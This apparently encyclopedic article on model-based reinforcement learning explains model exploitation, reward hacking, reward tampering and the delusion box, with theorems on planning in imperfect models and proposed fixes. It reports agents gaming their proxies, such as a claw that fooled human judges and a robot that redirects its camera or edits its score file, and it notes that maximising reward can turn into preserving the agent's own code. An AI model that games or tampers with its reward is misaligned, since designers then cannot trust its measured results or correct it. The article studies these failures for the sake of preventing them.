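# Proxy optimisation and overfitting to learned world models in model-based agents

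## What a model-based agent is and how it can lose touch with the world

A model-based agent is a computer system that learns to predict the results of its actions and chooses the action with the best predicted outcome. The part that makes the predictions is called its world model. Researchers use this design in robotics, games and automated driving, largely because it reduces the number of real trials needed. For example, a robot that can predict that a grip will slip can avoid that grip without first dropping the box. However, a predicted outcome can be good either because the action is good or because the prediction is wrong. The agent may therefore end up optimising the errors in its model, a stand-in for the goal, the signal that reports success, or the mere agreement of its predictions with its inputs, instead of the actual outcome.

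The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism with a "small-scale model" of outside reality in its head can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. He also wrote that any working model of a process is "bound somewhere to break down", because it differs from the thing it imitates. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) turned the idea into an algorithm, Dyna, which runs one learning process alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) showed with neural networks that an agent can train entirely inside its own learned model of a video game and then play the actual game.

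### The loop and its vocabulary

A designer wants a robot arm to lift a box off a table. A camera beside the table takes a picture at every step, and a scoring program gives each picture a score between 0 and 1. The designer trained that program on pictures that people had sorted into lifts and failures. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the robot optimises in place of what the designer wants.

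The robot goes through a cycle:

1. It moves its arm, at first more or less at random, and records the pictures, the motor commands and the scores.
2. It fits a world model to the records, adjusting a neural network until the network predicts the next picture and score from the present picture and command.
3. It chooses its next actions with the help of the model.
4. It carries them out, adds the results to the records, and returns to the fitting step.

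Ha and Schmidhuber describe the same cycle and explain that it is repeated because, in a difficult environment, an agent can reach some parts of the world only once it has some skill. For example, a robot arm that has never gripped anything has no records of gripping. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic World Modeling* that the agent's own experience also makes the model more accurate in just the regions that matter for its decisions.

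Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical reward, has standard terms for these ideas. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) presents them roughly as follows.

- State, s: the situation at one moment, with everything that matters for what comes next. Here it includes the positions of the arm and the box.
- Action, a: what the agent does in that state, such as a motor command.
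- Transition model, T(s′ | s, a): the probability of each next state s′, given the present state and action.
- Reward, r = R(s, a): the number the agent receives for a step. The robot's reward is the camera score.
- Policy, π(a | s): the rule by which the agent picks actions, written as the probability of each action in each state.
- Discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1: how much a reward loses in weight for each step of delay.
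- Return, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …: the sum of the rewards over time, with later ones discounted.
- Value function, Q(s, a) = E[G | s, a]: the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from there. Agents learn an estimate of it.

A small change in the discount factor γ can greatly change how much distant rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 fifty steps ahead counts for about 0.61 now. With γ = 0.9, it counts for about 0.005, so the robot has almost no reason to begin a lift that takes fifty steps. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), roughly measures how many steps ahead count. It is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.9.

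In reinforcement learning, a world model usually means a learned transition model and a learned reward predictor. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition and contrasts it with a looser use of the term for general-purpose simulators. The difference matters when people report progress. Chu and colleagues observe that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its pictures look, and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether the agent does its task better. Moerland and colleagues say the reward is usually easier to learn than the transition model because it is a single number. This applies only to predicting the reward, and the robot can predict the camera score perfectly even when the score is wrong about the box.

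### Planning on the spot, training in imagination, and doing without a model

An agent can use its world model while it is acting. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe decision-time planning as a computation that outputs a single action for the current state. Janner (2020), in *Model-based reinforcement learning*, calls the simplest version random shooting. The robot draws, say, a thousand random sequences of motor commands, runs each one through the model, and compares the predicted returns. In robotics, it usually carries out only the first command of the best sequence, takes a new picture, and plans again. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists MuZero and PlaNet, two well-known systems with learned models, as examples of decision-time planning.

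The other way is to use the model between actions, which is called background planning. The model generates imagined rollouts, which are sequences of simulated states and rewards, and the agent trains a policy or a value function on them. When it acts, the agent only has to apply the policy. Dyna and the game-playing agent of Ha and Schmidhuber both use background planning.

Model errors affect decision-time planning and background planning differently. A decision-time planner that replans at every step starts each plan from a new observation, which Janner notes can make up for small errors in the model. In background planning, an error enters the policy or value function during training and stays there until further training removes it. Alver and Precup found that background planning performed better in the classical, table-based versions of both methods, but that decision-time planning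 did as well or better in modern versions. One reason they give for the modern result is that decision-time planning updates its value estimates from real experience alone.

A model-free agent learns a policy or value function directly from experience, without a model to plan with. Moerland and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of agent by reversibility. An agent with a model can return to the same state repeatedly and try different actions, whereas a model-free agent has to continue from wherever its last action left it. The distinction is not sharp. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a characterisation of planning that does not require an explicit world model, so a nominally model-free network can count as planning.

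### Four ways to fail at lifting a box

Suppose the robot has few records of fast sideways swipes near the box, and its transition model wrongly predicts that one such swipe will make the box jump into the hand. Of a thousand candidate sequences, 999 have sensible predictions and one includes this error. The robot plans by picking the sequence with the highest predicted return, so it picks that one. An error in one prediction out of a thousand therefore determines what the robot does every time it plans from that position. Researchers call the imagined jump a hallucination and the robot's preference for it model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some policy above another when their order in the real environment is the reverse.

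Here only the transition model is at fault, since the scoring program would give a low score to the actual result, a box still on the table. When the robot swipes and the box stays put, its records contradict the model, and the next round of fitting can correct it. A robot that trains on a fixed set of records and never swipes gets no such correction. Janner explains that small errors compound when a model builds each prediction on the last, and recommends short imagined rollouts that start from states the agent has really visited.

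Neither remedy helps when a robot's transition model is right but its scoring program, the learned reward, is wrong. For example, the arm might discover that holding its open hand between the camera and the box, at the right distance, makes the picture look like a lift. The program scores this 0.95, just as the model predicted. More data would only confirm that the trick works, and the agent can find it with short rollouts as easily as with long ones. The result is reward hacking, in which the agent scores highly on the proxy but fails at the intended goal.

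Something very close to this happened in an experiment retold in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning. People judged a robotic claw by choosing between pairs of short video clips. They had only one viewpoint, and the claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The mistake began with the human judges, so a learned reward that copied their judgement more faithfully would have copied the mistake as well. The team instead fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth.

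Giving the scoring program a better view is no protection if the robot can reach the equipment. In this version the scoring program is excellent and has three cameras, but the arm can knock a camera round until it points at a poster of a hand holding a box, or it can write to the file where the program stores its score. This is reward tampering, a change to the process that produces, reports or updates the reward. An older name for its best-known form is wireheading. In the limiting case, the "delusion box", an agent gets a device that lets it write its own observations. The transition model correctly predicts what knocking the bracket will do, and the scoring program correctly scores the picture it receives. The fault lies in the objective, which counts the score regardless of how it came about, and in the physical arrangement that leaves the score within the robot's reach.

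Improving the world model fixes the jumping box but can make tampering worse, since a robot with a crude model may never work out that the bracket turns. The line between tampering and the staged picture is fuzzy. A hand in front of the lens changes the scene, while turning the lens changes the apparatus. A photograph taped over the lens could count as either, depending on where one decides that the reward process begins.

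The last failure can happen without a camera score. The designer stops rewarding lifts and instead rewards the robot for predicting its next picture accurately, hoping that a robot that predicts well will have come to understand boxes. The robot folds its arm and keeps still. Every picture is then the same as the one before, so the prediction error drops almost to zero, but the robot never lifts the box. A more accurate model would not help, because the model is already accurate about everything the robot encounters. Locking the camera and the score file would not help either. The objective is again at fault, but this time because it measures the model on inputs that the robot's own actions select.

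Reversing the reward causes the opposite problem. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest rewarding an agent for inputs its model predicts badly, a form of curiosity that would lead it to unfamiliar places. Dharna and colleagues describe how a similar reward failed when an agent learning the game Pokémon Red was rewarded for screens unlike those it had already seen. The agent left the starting room quickly, then got stuck in the first town beside some animated water and flowers, where the moving pixels kept producing new screens. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem. The agent's developer solved it by raising the threshold for what counted as new.

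A model-free agent can stage pictures and tamper with cameras as well as any other agent, though it may take longer to learn this by trial and error. But it has no imagined rollouts that could lead it to choose the jumping box.

### What would count as evidence

The basic measurement is the difference between a policy's return in the world model and its return in the environment. A large difference means that the model predicts that policy's return poorly.

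With the staged picture and the turned camera, however, that gap can be zero, because the robot predicted its score correctly. Detecting these cases requires measuring the real result without the camera, for instance with a scale under the table that shows less weight when the box is in the air. To detect the problem in the robot that keeps still, one can compare its small prediction error with how well it performs when somebody makes it move the box.

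Even a large gap doesn't identify the cause, but an experimenter can find it by changing one part at a time. They can replace the learned transition model with an exact physics simulator, replace the camera score with the scale, or bolt the camera down and protect the file. If only one of these changes makes the failure disappear, the part it changed was responsible. If the failure just takes a different form, there was more than one fault.

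Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment shows that the measurement is useful but hard to interpret. Their agent had to dodge fireballs in a scene from the game Doom, and its score was the number of steps it survived, up to a maximum of 2,100. They trained it inside the learned model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the model adds to each next frame. Then they tested each policy in the actual game. A random policy survived an average of 210 steps in the game.

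| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy was nearly perfect in imagination and no better than chance in the game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at this setting the imagined monsters failed to shoot whatever the agent did. Almost any behaviour would have scored well, so the top row is not evidence that the policy learned to exploit loopholes in its model. Their better evidence for exploitation comes from early runs, where the agent caused the model's error by moving in ways that kept the monsters from firing or put out a fireball that was already forming.

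Running an untrained policy in the same model as a control could distinguish the two explanations. If the model overrates the untrained policy as much as the trained one, the model is simply inaccurate. If it overrates the trained policy far more, the policy has learned to exploit the model's errors. The published comparison doesn't include the random policy's score in the model, so the table alone doesn't show how much each explanation contributes to the gap.

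## Theorems about planning in an imperfect model

A plan can look better in a world model than it really is, even when the model doesn't overrate plans in general. The agent picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and a high prediction is more likely than a low one to contain an error in the plan's favour. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied it in decision analysis, where people also rank options by estimated value.

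Suppose all of the robot's plans are worth exactly 0, and the model's error for each plan is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each prediction is then right on average. But the robot carries out the plan with the highest predicted value, and that prediction will be too high by about 1.5 on average if there are 10 plans, 2.5 if there are 100 and 3.2 if there are 1,000.

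When prediction errors are normally distributed, searching a hundred times as many plans only about doubles the overrating. Rare, large errors have a stronger effect in large searches. If one plan in a thousand has a far too optimistic prediction, like the swipe that makes the box jump into the hand, a search over 10 plans includes such a plan about 1% of the time, and a search over 1,000 does about 63% of the time. In a 2007 correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the plans' true values lie further apart.

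If all the predictions are equally noisy, the plan with the highest prediction is still the best choice, though the robot should expect less from it than predicted. When some predictions are noisier than others, that plan may not be the best choice. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards the average value of such plans, and pulls noisier estimates harder. Suppose the true values of plans have mean 0 and variance 1. A prediction of 3 with error variance 4 then shrinks to 0.6, while a prediction of 2 with error variance 0.25 shrinks only to 1.6, so the second plan now ranks higher. To use this correction, the robot would have to know how unreliable its predictions about sideways swipes are, and it has few records of such swipes.

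### How one-step errors build up

The optimiser's curse starts from errors in the value of whole plans. The simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning, bounds those errors in terms of the model's single-step error. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the original lemma and a sharper version.

Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. If a grip really slips 1% of the time and the model predicts 2%, the error for that action is 0.01. Let h be the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), and let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no policy can earn a return above h. If the model predicts rewards exactly, the original lemma guarantees that its error about any policy's return is at most

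δ · h · (h − 1).

The possible error grows with the square of the horizon h because transition errors compound. At each step, the model can assign a share δ of the probability to the wrong next states, and its predictions of total reward from those states can be off by up to about h. This can happen at about h steps, so the total error can reach about δh². Errors in predicted rewards add up only in proportion to h, because a wrong reward at one step doesn't change the robot's predicted state.

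Lobel and Parr point out that the original lemma overcounts. It lets the model misplace a fresh share δ at every step, until it has misplaced more than all the probability there is. They instead track how much of the predicted distribution still overlaps with the real one. After t steps, at least (1 − δ)^t of it does, which for δ = 0.01 is still 37% after 100 steps. The limit then becomes

B = δ · h · (h − 1) / (1 + δ · (h − 1)).

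For a model with δ = 0.01, the two versions give these limits:

| Effective horizon | Highest possible return | Original limit on the error | Sharper limit, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At a horizon of 1,000, the original limit is about ten times the highest possible return, so it gives no information. Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to prove that the sharper limit can't be improved. To put the example in terms of the robot, suppose it is holding the box up and scores 1 at every step. In reality the grip never fails, but the model predicts a 1% chance of dropping the box at each step, and once the box drops, the score stays at 0. With h = 100, the real return is 100 and the predicted return is about 63.

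The lemma also limits how much the robot can lose by planning in the model. In the worst case, the model's estimate is B too low for the best policy and B too high for the policy that the robot picks, so the robot loses at most 2B. For δ = 0.01, this bound is about 1.7 out of 10 at a horizon of 10 steps, but at 100 steps it is 99.5 out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing.

### Models that rank policies in the wrong order

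A wrong prediction does no harm if the best policy still comes out on top. For example, if a model halved the return of every policy, the robot would choose exactly as it would with a perfect model. This is why *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by the order of policies or, in symbols, by the existence of two policies, π and π′, such that

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π),

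where J is a policy's expected return. The definition copies one for rewards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, with the environment held fixed.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses an order, although it turns some differences into ties. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Small changes in the true values also matter. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen.

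Skalse and colleagues proved that, on large sets of policies, nearly every proxy is hackable. The exceptions are trivial proxies, which give all policies the same return, and equivalent proxies, which rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same for transition models.

The proof is short for policies that may change over time. Suppose the best policy in the model is also the best in reality, and likewise for the worst. The robot can mix these two policies by tossing a weighted coin once, at the start, to choose which to follow. Suppose another policy is worth as much in the model as a mixture with a 30% chance of the best policy, but as much in reality as one with a 50% chance. A mixture with a 40% chance is then better than that policy in the model but worse in reality. To rule out such pairs, the two percentages must be equal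 for every policy, and then the model ranks all policies correctly.

Policies that follow the same rule at every step need a different argument, because an agent with such a policy can't toss a coin once and remember the result. In a corridor, tossing a coin once to choose between "always left" and "always right" is different from tossing it again at each step. Skalse and colleagues' argument about rewards used the fact that a policy's return is linear in the reward. The return isn't linear in the transition probabilities, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses gradients, which give the direction of the small policy change that raises the return fastest.

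Suppose the robot can adjust how often it swipes in one state and how often it grips slowly in another. In the model, each extra unit of swiping adds 3 to the return and each extra unit of slow gripping adds 1. In reality, swiping adds 1 and slow gripping adds 3. If the robot swipes 0.01 more and grips slowly 0.01 less, its return rises by 0.02 in the model and falls by 0.02 in reality, so the old and new policies are a misranked pair.

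Such a change exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions. If they point the same way throughout some region of policies, the model and reality must rank all policies alike, because a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and the values of such a function in a small region determine it everywhere. So any model that is neither trivial nor equivalent misranks at least one pair of policies.

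The theorem requires a set of policies in which every action probability can vary a little, so it still applies if the set is restricted to policies within some margin of the best return, or to policies that are almost deterministic. But if every policy in the set comes within 0.1 of the best real return, misranking two of them lowers the real return by at most 0.1. This bound does not apply to policies that come within 0.1 of the best predicted return, which are the ones a planner produces.

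### What carries over between rewards and models

Any misranking that a false transition model causes could also have come from a false reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows this by constructing a reward function that rewards the states and actions that the wrongly preferred policy visits more often. However, some misrankings caused by a false reward could not have come from a false transition model. For example, suppose a device gives a reward of 1 for each press of its left button, whatever happens next. A false reward for pressing the right button instead reverses the ranking of "always left" and "always right". No false transition model can do that, because what follows a press does not affect the reward.

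Rewards and models also differ on finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, so at the first tie the changed reward ranks some policies equally without reversing any. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies must differ in more than one dimension of behaviour, and finds that the guarantee has no counterpart for transition models.

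This result does little damage to the case for world models. The counterexample has two rooms, and the left button gives reward in one while the right button gives reward in the other. Its three policies are to press the rewarded button in both rooms, to press the wrong button in both rooms, and to always press left. Every possible transition model ranks these policies in the same, correct order. The guarantee fails here because no model ranks them incorrectly, so an agent choosing among them would be safe whichever model it used.

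Finite sets are also common in practice. For example, a robot may compare a thousand candidate plans, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that its model misranks any of them. If the candidates' real returns all differ from one another by more than 2B, the simulation lemma guarantees that the model ranks them correctly.

### The safe horizon

The theorem counts even the smallest reversal, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a version of exploitability with a tolerance. A model is ε-exploitable if some policy is better than another by more than ε in the model but worse by more than ε in reality.

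For such a pair,

[J_real(π) − J_model(π)] + [J_model(π′) − J_real(π′)] > 2ε.

Each bracket is the model's error about a single policy, which the simulation lemma limits to B. So B must be larger than ε, and as long as B is at most ε no such pair exists. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a tolerance of ε = 1, the safe horizon simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ steps. A model error of δ = 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and δ = 0.0001 gives 101, so planning about ten times further ahead requires a model error a hundred times smaller.

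The required accuracy rises this much partly because the tolerance stays at 1 while the highest possible return grows from 11 to 101. If the tolerance instead stays at one eleventh of the highest return, δ = 0.001 is enough for 101 steps. A designer who cares about the percentage of the return lost, rather than the absolute amount, therefore needs ten times the accuracy for ten times the horizon.

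The formula is exact in the worst case. Suppose grip A always holds and grip B slips with probability δ at each step, but the model swaps the two. Just past the safe horizon, the robot chooses grip B and loses more than ε. At a horizon of 100 steps with δ = 0.01, it loses half its return.

### Shorter plans when data are scarce

The safe horizon compares policies over the same horizon in the model and in reality, but a designer usually can't shorten the actual task. If lifting a box takes fifty steps, a robot that ranks policies correctly over ten steps may still never lift it.

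In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues separate the horizon of the task from the horizon used for planning. They treat a long planning horizon as a cause of overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in a small data set. With a fixed reward, they count the policies that could be optimal under some transition model. If the planner looks only at the immediate reward, there is one such policy, barring ties. A longer horizon can add policies to this set but never removes any, and with ten states and two actions the set eventually includes at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner with more policies to choose from has more chances to pick one that looks good only because of errors in its model.

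Suppose the robot has tried every action n times in every state, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With high probability, its loss from planning with horizon h, when the task has horizon h_task, is at most

(h_task − h) + 2h² · c,

where c shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and also depends on the number of candidate policies. The part h_task − h is the cost of ignoring the distant future, and it falls as the planner looks further ahead. The part 2h² · c is the cost of planning in an estimated model, and it rises. If one treats c as independent of h, the total is lowest at h = 1/(4c). The best horizon then grows with the square root of n, so planning ten times further ahead takes a hundred times as much data.

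Jiang and colleagues tested this on randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions. As the planning horizon grew, the policies improved steadily in the estimated models, but in the true environments they improved and then got worse. The turning point moved to longer horizons as the number of samples per state-action pair rose from 2 to 20. The formula is far more conservative. For an environment of this size and 95% confidence, it gives a horizon of 10 steps only with about 11,000 samples of every action in every state. It predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but a designer couldn't use it to choose a horizon.

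A similar pattern appears with neural world models. *HaM-World* (2026) kept the trained models fixed and varied only how far ahead the planner looked. The best setting was between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, scores on three of the four tasks were between 8.8% and 85.8% lower than at their usual setting. Model error may not explain the whole drop, because the planner drew a fixed number of action sequences and longer sequences are harder to search.

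### False models that plan well

Some large model errors make no difference to planning. Suppose a failed grip pushes the box a little to the left, but the model predicts that the box moves to the right. The model is completely wrong about the next state, so δ = 1. But if the box is equally easy to lift in either position, the error doesn't make the robot's plan any worse.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) defines this idea precisely using the Bellman update, the calculation at the centre of most planning methods. The update takes an estimate of each state's worth and computes a new estimate for the present state by adding the expected immediate reward to γ times the expected worth of the next state. Given a set of policies and a set of value functions, a model is value equivalent to the environment if both produce the same updates for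 every policy and value function in those sets. The model of the box is value equivalent as long as every value function in the set gives the left and right positions the same worth.

The practical argument for value equivalence is that a model with limited capacity should use it for what matters to the task. A model trained to predict pictures may devote much of its capacity to irrelevant details, such as the pattern of a tablecloth. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, describes how models trained for value equivalence can ignore such details. Grimm argues that the principle helps explain MuZero's success.

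However, the guarantee covers only the chosen policies and value functions. If the designer later asks the robot to push the box to the left, the two positions no longer have equal value and the model becomes harmful. The model can also become harmful if a planner considers a policy outside the chosen set. A value-equivalent model can therefore be safer on one task than its prediction error suggests, but exploitable on the next.

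### From a misranked pair to a real loss

An agent won't necessarily move from the better policy in a misranked pair to the worse one. In the example of swiping and slow gripping, the misranked policies differed by more of one action and less of the other. An agent that follows the model's gradient would instead increase both, in a ratio of 3 to 1. If it swipes 0.03 more and grips slowly 0.01 more, its return rises by 0.10 in the model and by 0.06 in reality. Following the model's gradient lowers the real return only where the model's gradient and the real one point in largely opposite directions. This may happen later in training, once the agent has made the improvements that raise return both in the model and in reality.

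Skalse and colleagues note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts pairs that are no cause for concern, such as those involving complicated behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a solution to climate change, however the proxy scores it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to what a designer cares about. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking then occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. Applied to world models, this definition would exclude harmless misrankings but include cases where planning makes a robot perform worse than its base policy.

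The size of the loss depends on more than the size of the model's error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares several false models of a three-state environment where the highest possible return is 10. A model with error δ = 0.81 misranked policies by at most 0.66, while a more accurate one with δ = 0.64 misranked them by up to 4.35. The guaranteed upper limits on misranking were 8.79 and 8.52, which are too close to indicate this difference.

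Where a model's errors lie matters more than their average size. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song et al., 2023) shows that an agent's loss in the real environment depends on how well it has planned within its model and on the model's errors in the states that its own policy visits and those that a better policy would visit. Errors elsewhere do not add to the loss. The paper describes an environment with one critical choice, where a wrong turn causes a large loss and everything afterwards matters little. A model that is wrong only about this choice has a lower average prediction error than a model that is right about the choice and wrong everywhere else, but it leads to a much worse plan.

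*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a practical case of the same mismatch. Of three trained versions of a world model on a navigation task, the one with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst for long-horizon planning. The versions also differed in how many past observations they used, so differences in their accuracy may not explain the planning results.

An agent that keeps collecting data tends to correct predictions that are too optimistic, as with the jumping box, but not those that are too pessimistic. If the model underrates a good grip, the robot never tries it and so never collects the data that would correct the error. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the process as a game in which one player improves the policy inside the model and the other fits the model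 to the data the policy collects. They prove that when neither player can do much better, the policy is close to optimal, apart from a term for how badly the model predicts where the best policy would go. More data from the current policy doesn't necessarily reduce that term. Experiments in simulated control measure the gap between imagined and real returns when an agent has only a fixed set of records.

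The exploitability theorem and the safe horizon assume a finite number of states and actions, whereas the result of Rajeswaran and colleagues covers continuous ones. The theorem and the safe horizon also assume that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A robot's camera image doesn't meet this assumption, because a picture of a box doesn't show how heavy the box is.

The worst-case error δ is a bigger obstacle in practice. To calculate it, a designer would have to know the true probabilities for every action in every state, including states the robot has never reached. If the model is completely wrong about a single action, δ = 1 and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 falls to two steps, even if the robot never has a reason to take that action. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) addresses this by learning how much model error accumulates around each state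 and setting the planning horizon there to match. The robot could then plan far ahead in open space, where it has many records, and only a few steps ahead when it is about to swipe at the box.

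## Formal models of agents that can alter their reward or observations

A robot scored on its camera images could raise its score by turning the camera towards a poster, even if its world model were perfect. Several formal models therefore leave out prediction errors and describe what an agent's objective favours when the agent can change its own reward or observations.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run such an agent, but because it plans as well as its information allows, any failure must come from its objective.

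Ring and Orseau place a delusion box between the environment and the agent. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program d. The box runs d on the environment's output o, and the agent receives d(o) instead of o. At the start, d leaves o unchanged. For the robot arm, the delusion box would be a filter on the camera feed that the robot can program.

They compare four agents with different objectives. A reward-seeking agent maximises the rewards it receives over a fixed number of future steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and arrive as part of its input, so it can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let p be the probability it gives to having a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Per step, using the box is worth at least p · 1. Not using it is worth at most p · r̄ + (1 − p) · 1. So the agent uses the box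 at the latest when

p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

With r̄ = 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is 67% sure that the box exists, and with r̄ = 0.9, once it is 91% sure. These thresholds are conservative because they are calculated as if trying to use a nonexistent box earns nothing, while honest work in a world without a box earns the full reward of 1. If honest work earns 0.5 in both worlds, the threshold is 50%.

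A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose that reaching the goal takes ten steps of real lifting, but that a box, if it exists, could satisfy the goal with three fake pictures in a row. The agent then tries the box if it assigns a probability p greater than 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128, to the box existing. Because the real lifting takes seven steps longer, the agent tries the box even if it is 99% sure that there is no box.

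A prediction-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 for each input it predicts correctly. Once it assigns more than half of its probability to environments with a delusion box, it programs the box to output a predictable sequence, so it no longer risks errors in predicting the outside world.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate environments as it can. The delusion box doesn't help it do this, because the agent wrote the program that produces the box's output, so that output can't distinguish one outside world from another. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will not use the box consistently. Their argument covers a version that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

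Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but avoiding the delusion box doesn't necessarily make an agent useful. For example, a knowledge-seeking robot has no reason to lift a box once it knows what lifting does. Noise could also distract it, much as animated water distracted the Pokémon agent. Ring and Orseau model environments as deterministic programs, so each unpredictable pixel rules out some of those programs and counts as knowledge.

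A reward-seeking agent that uses the delusion box replaces only its reward and can still observe the world, whereas a goal-seeking or prediction-seeking agent has to replace its observations and can no longer observe the world. This difference matters in the second half of the paper, where the environment can overwrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box receives a reward of 1 at every step for as long as its original code keeps running. Ring and Orseau show that, in a simplified case where the only alternative code is a trivial program that always outputs zeros, maximising reward becomes the same as preserving the code. A prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because watching for threats means receiving inputs that it may fail to predict.

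### Treating reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes one response, value reinforcement learning, in which the reward is evidence about a goal that the agent doesn't know. The agent tries to achieve this goal and uses rewards to learn what it is.

This change isn't enough by itself, as their chess example shows. The agent considers two possible goals, and gives the true one a probability of 2/3. Both goals value a neutral position at 0, but a lost game is worth −1 under the true goal and +1 under the false one. If the agent deliberately loses and sets its reward sensor to report 1, it will become certain that losing is good, because a reward of 1 for a lost game fits only the false goal. It therefore values this plan at 1, compared with 0 for a neutral position. The agent is faking evidence for a goal that is easier to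 achieve, rather than faking a reward for its own sake. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent gives every action the same value as an ordinary reward-seeking agent does.

Their solution compares two probabilities for each state s and reward r:

- B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report r in that state.
- C(r | s) is the probability that the true goal assigns the value r to that state, according to the agent's present beliefs about the goal.

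The consistency condition allows the agent to take an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that might result. In the chess example, losing with a sensor fixed at 1 gives B = 1 for a reward of 1, but C = 1/3, so the condition forbids it. Losing without tampering with the sensor gives 1/3 for both, so the condition allows it. The agent values this second kind of loss at 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · (−1) = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

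The condition ensures that the agent can't expect an action to shift its beliefs about the goal in a particular direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk there is informative, but deciding to look shouldn't by itself make milk more likely, as it would if one also planned to hold a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. They prove that for any permitted action a the value reduces to

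V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) · Σᵤ C(u) · u(s),

where u ranges over the possible goals. The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. It still learns from the rewards that arrive.

If the robot arm pointed the camera at the poster, it would almost certainly get a high score. But the robot assigns a low probability to its goal giving a high value to a box lying on the table, so the condition rules out the action. The designer doesn't need to list every way of tampering with a camera.

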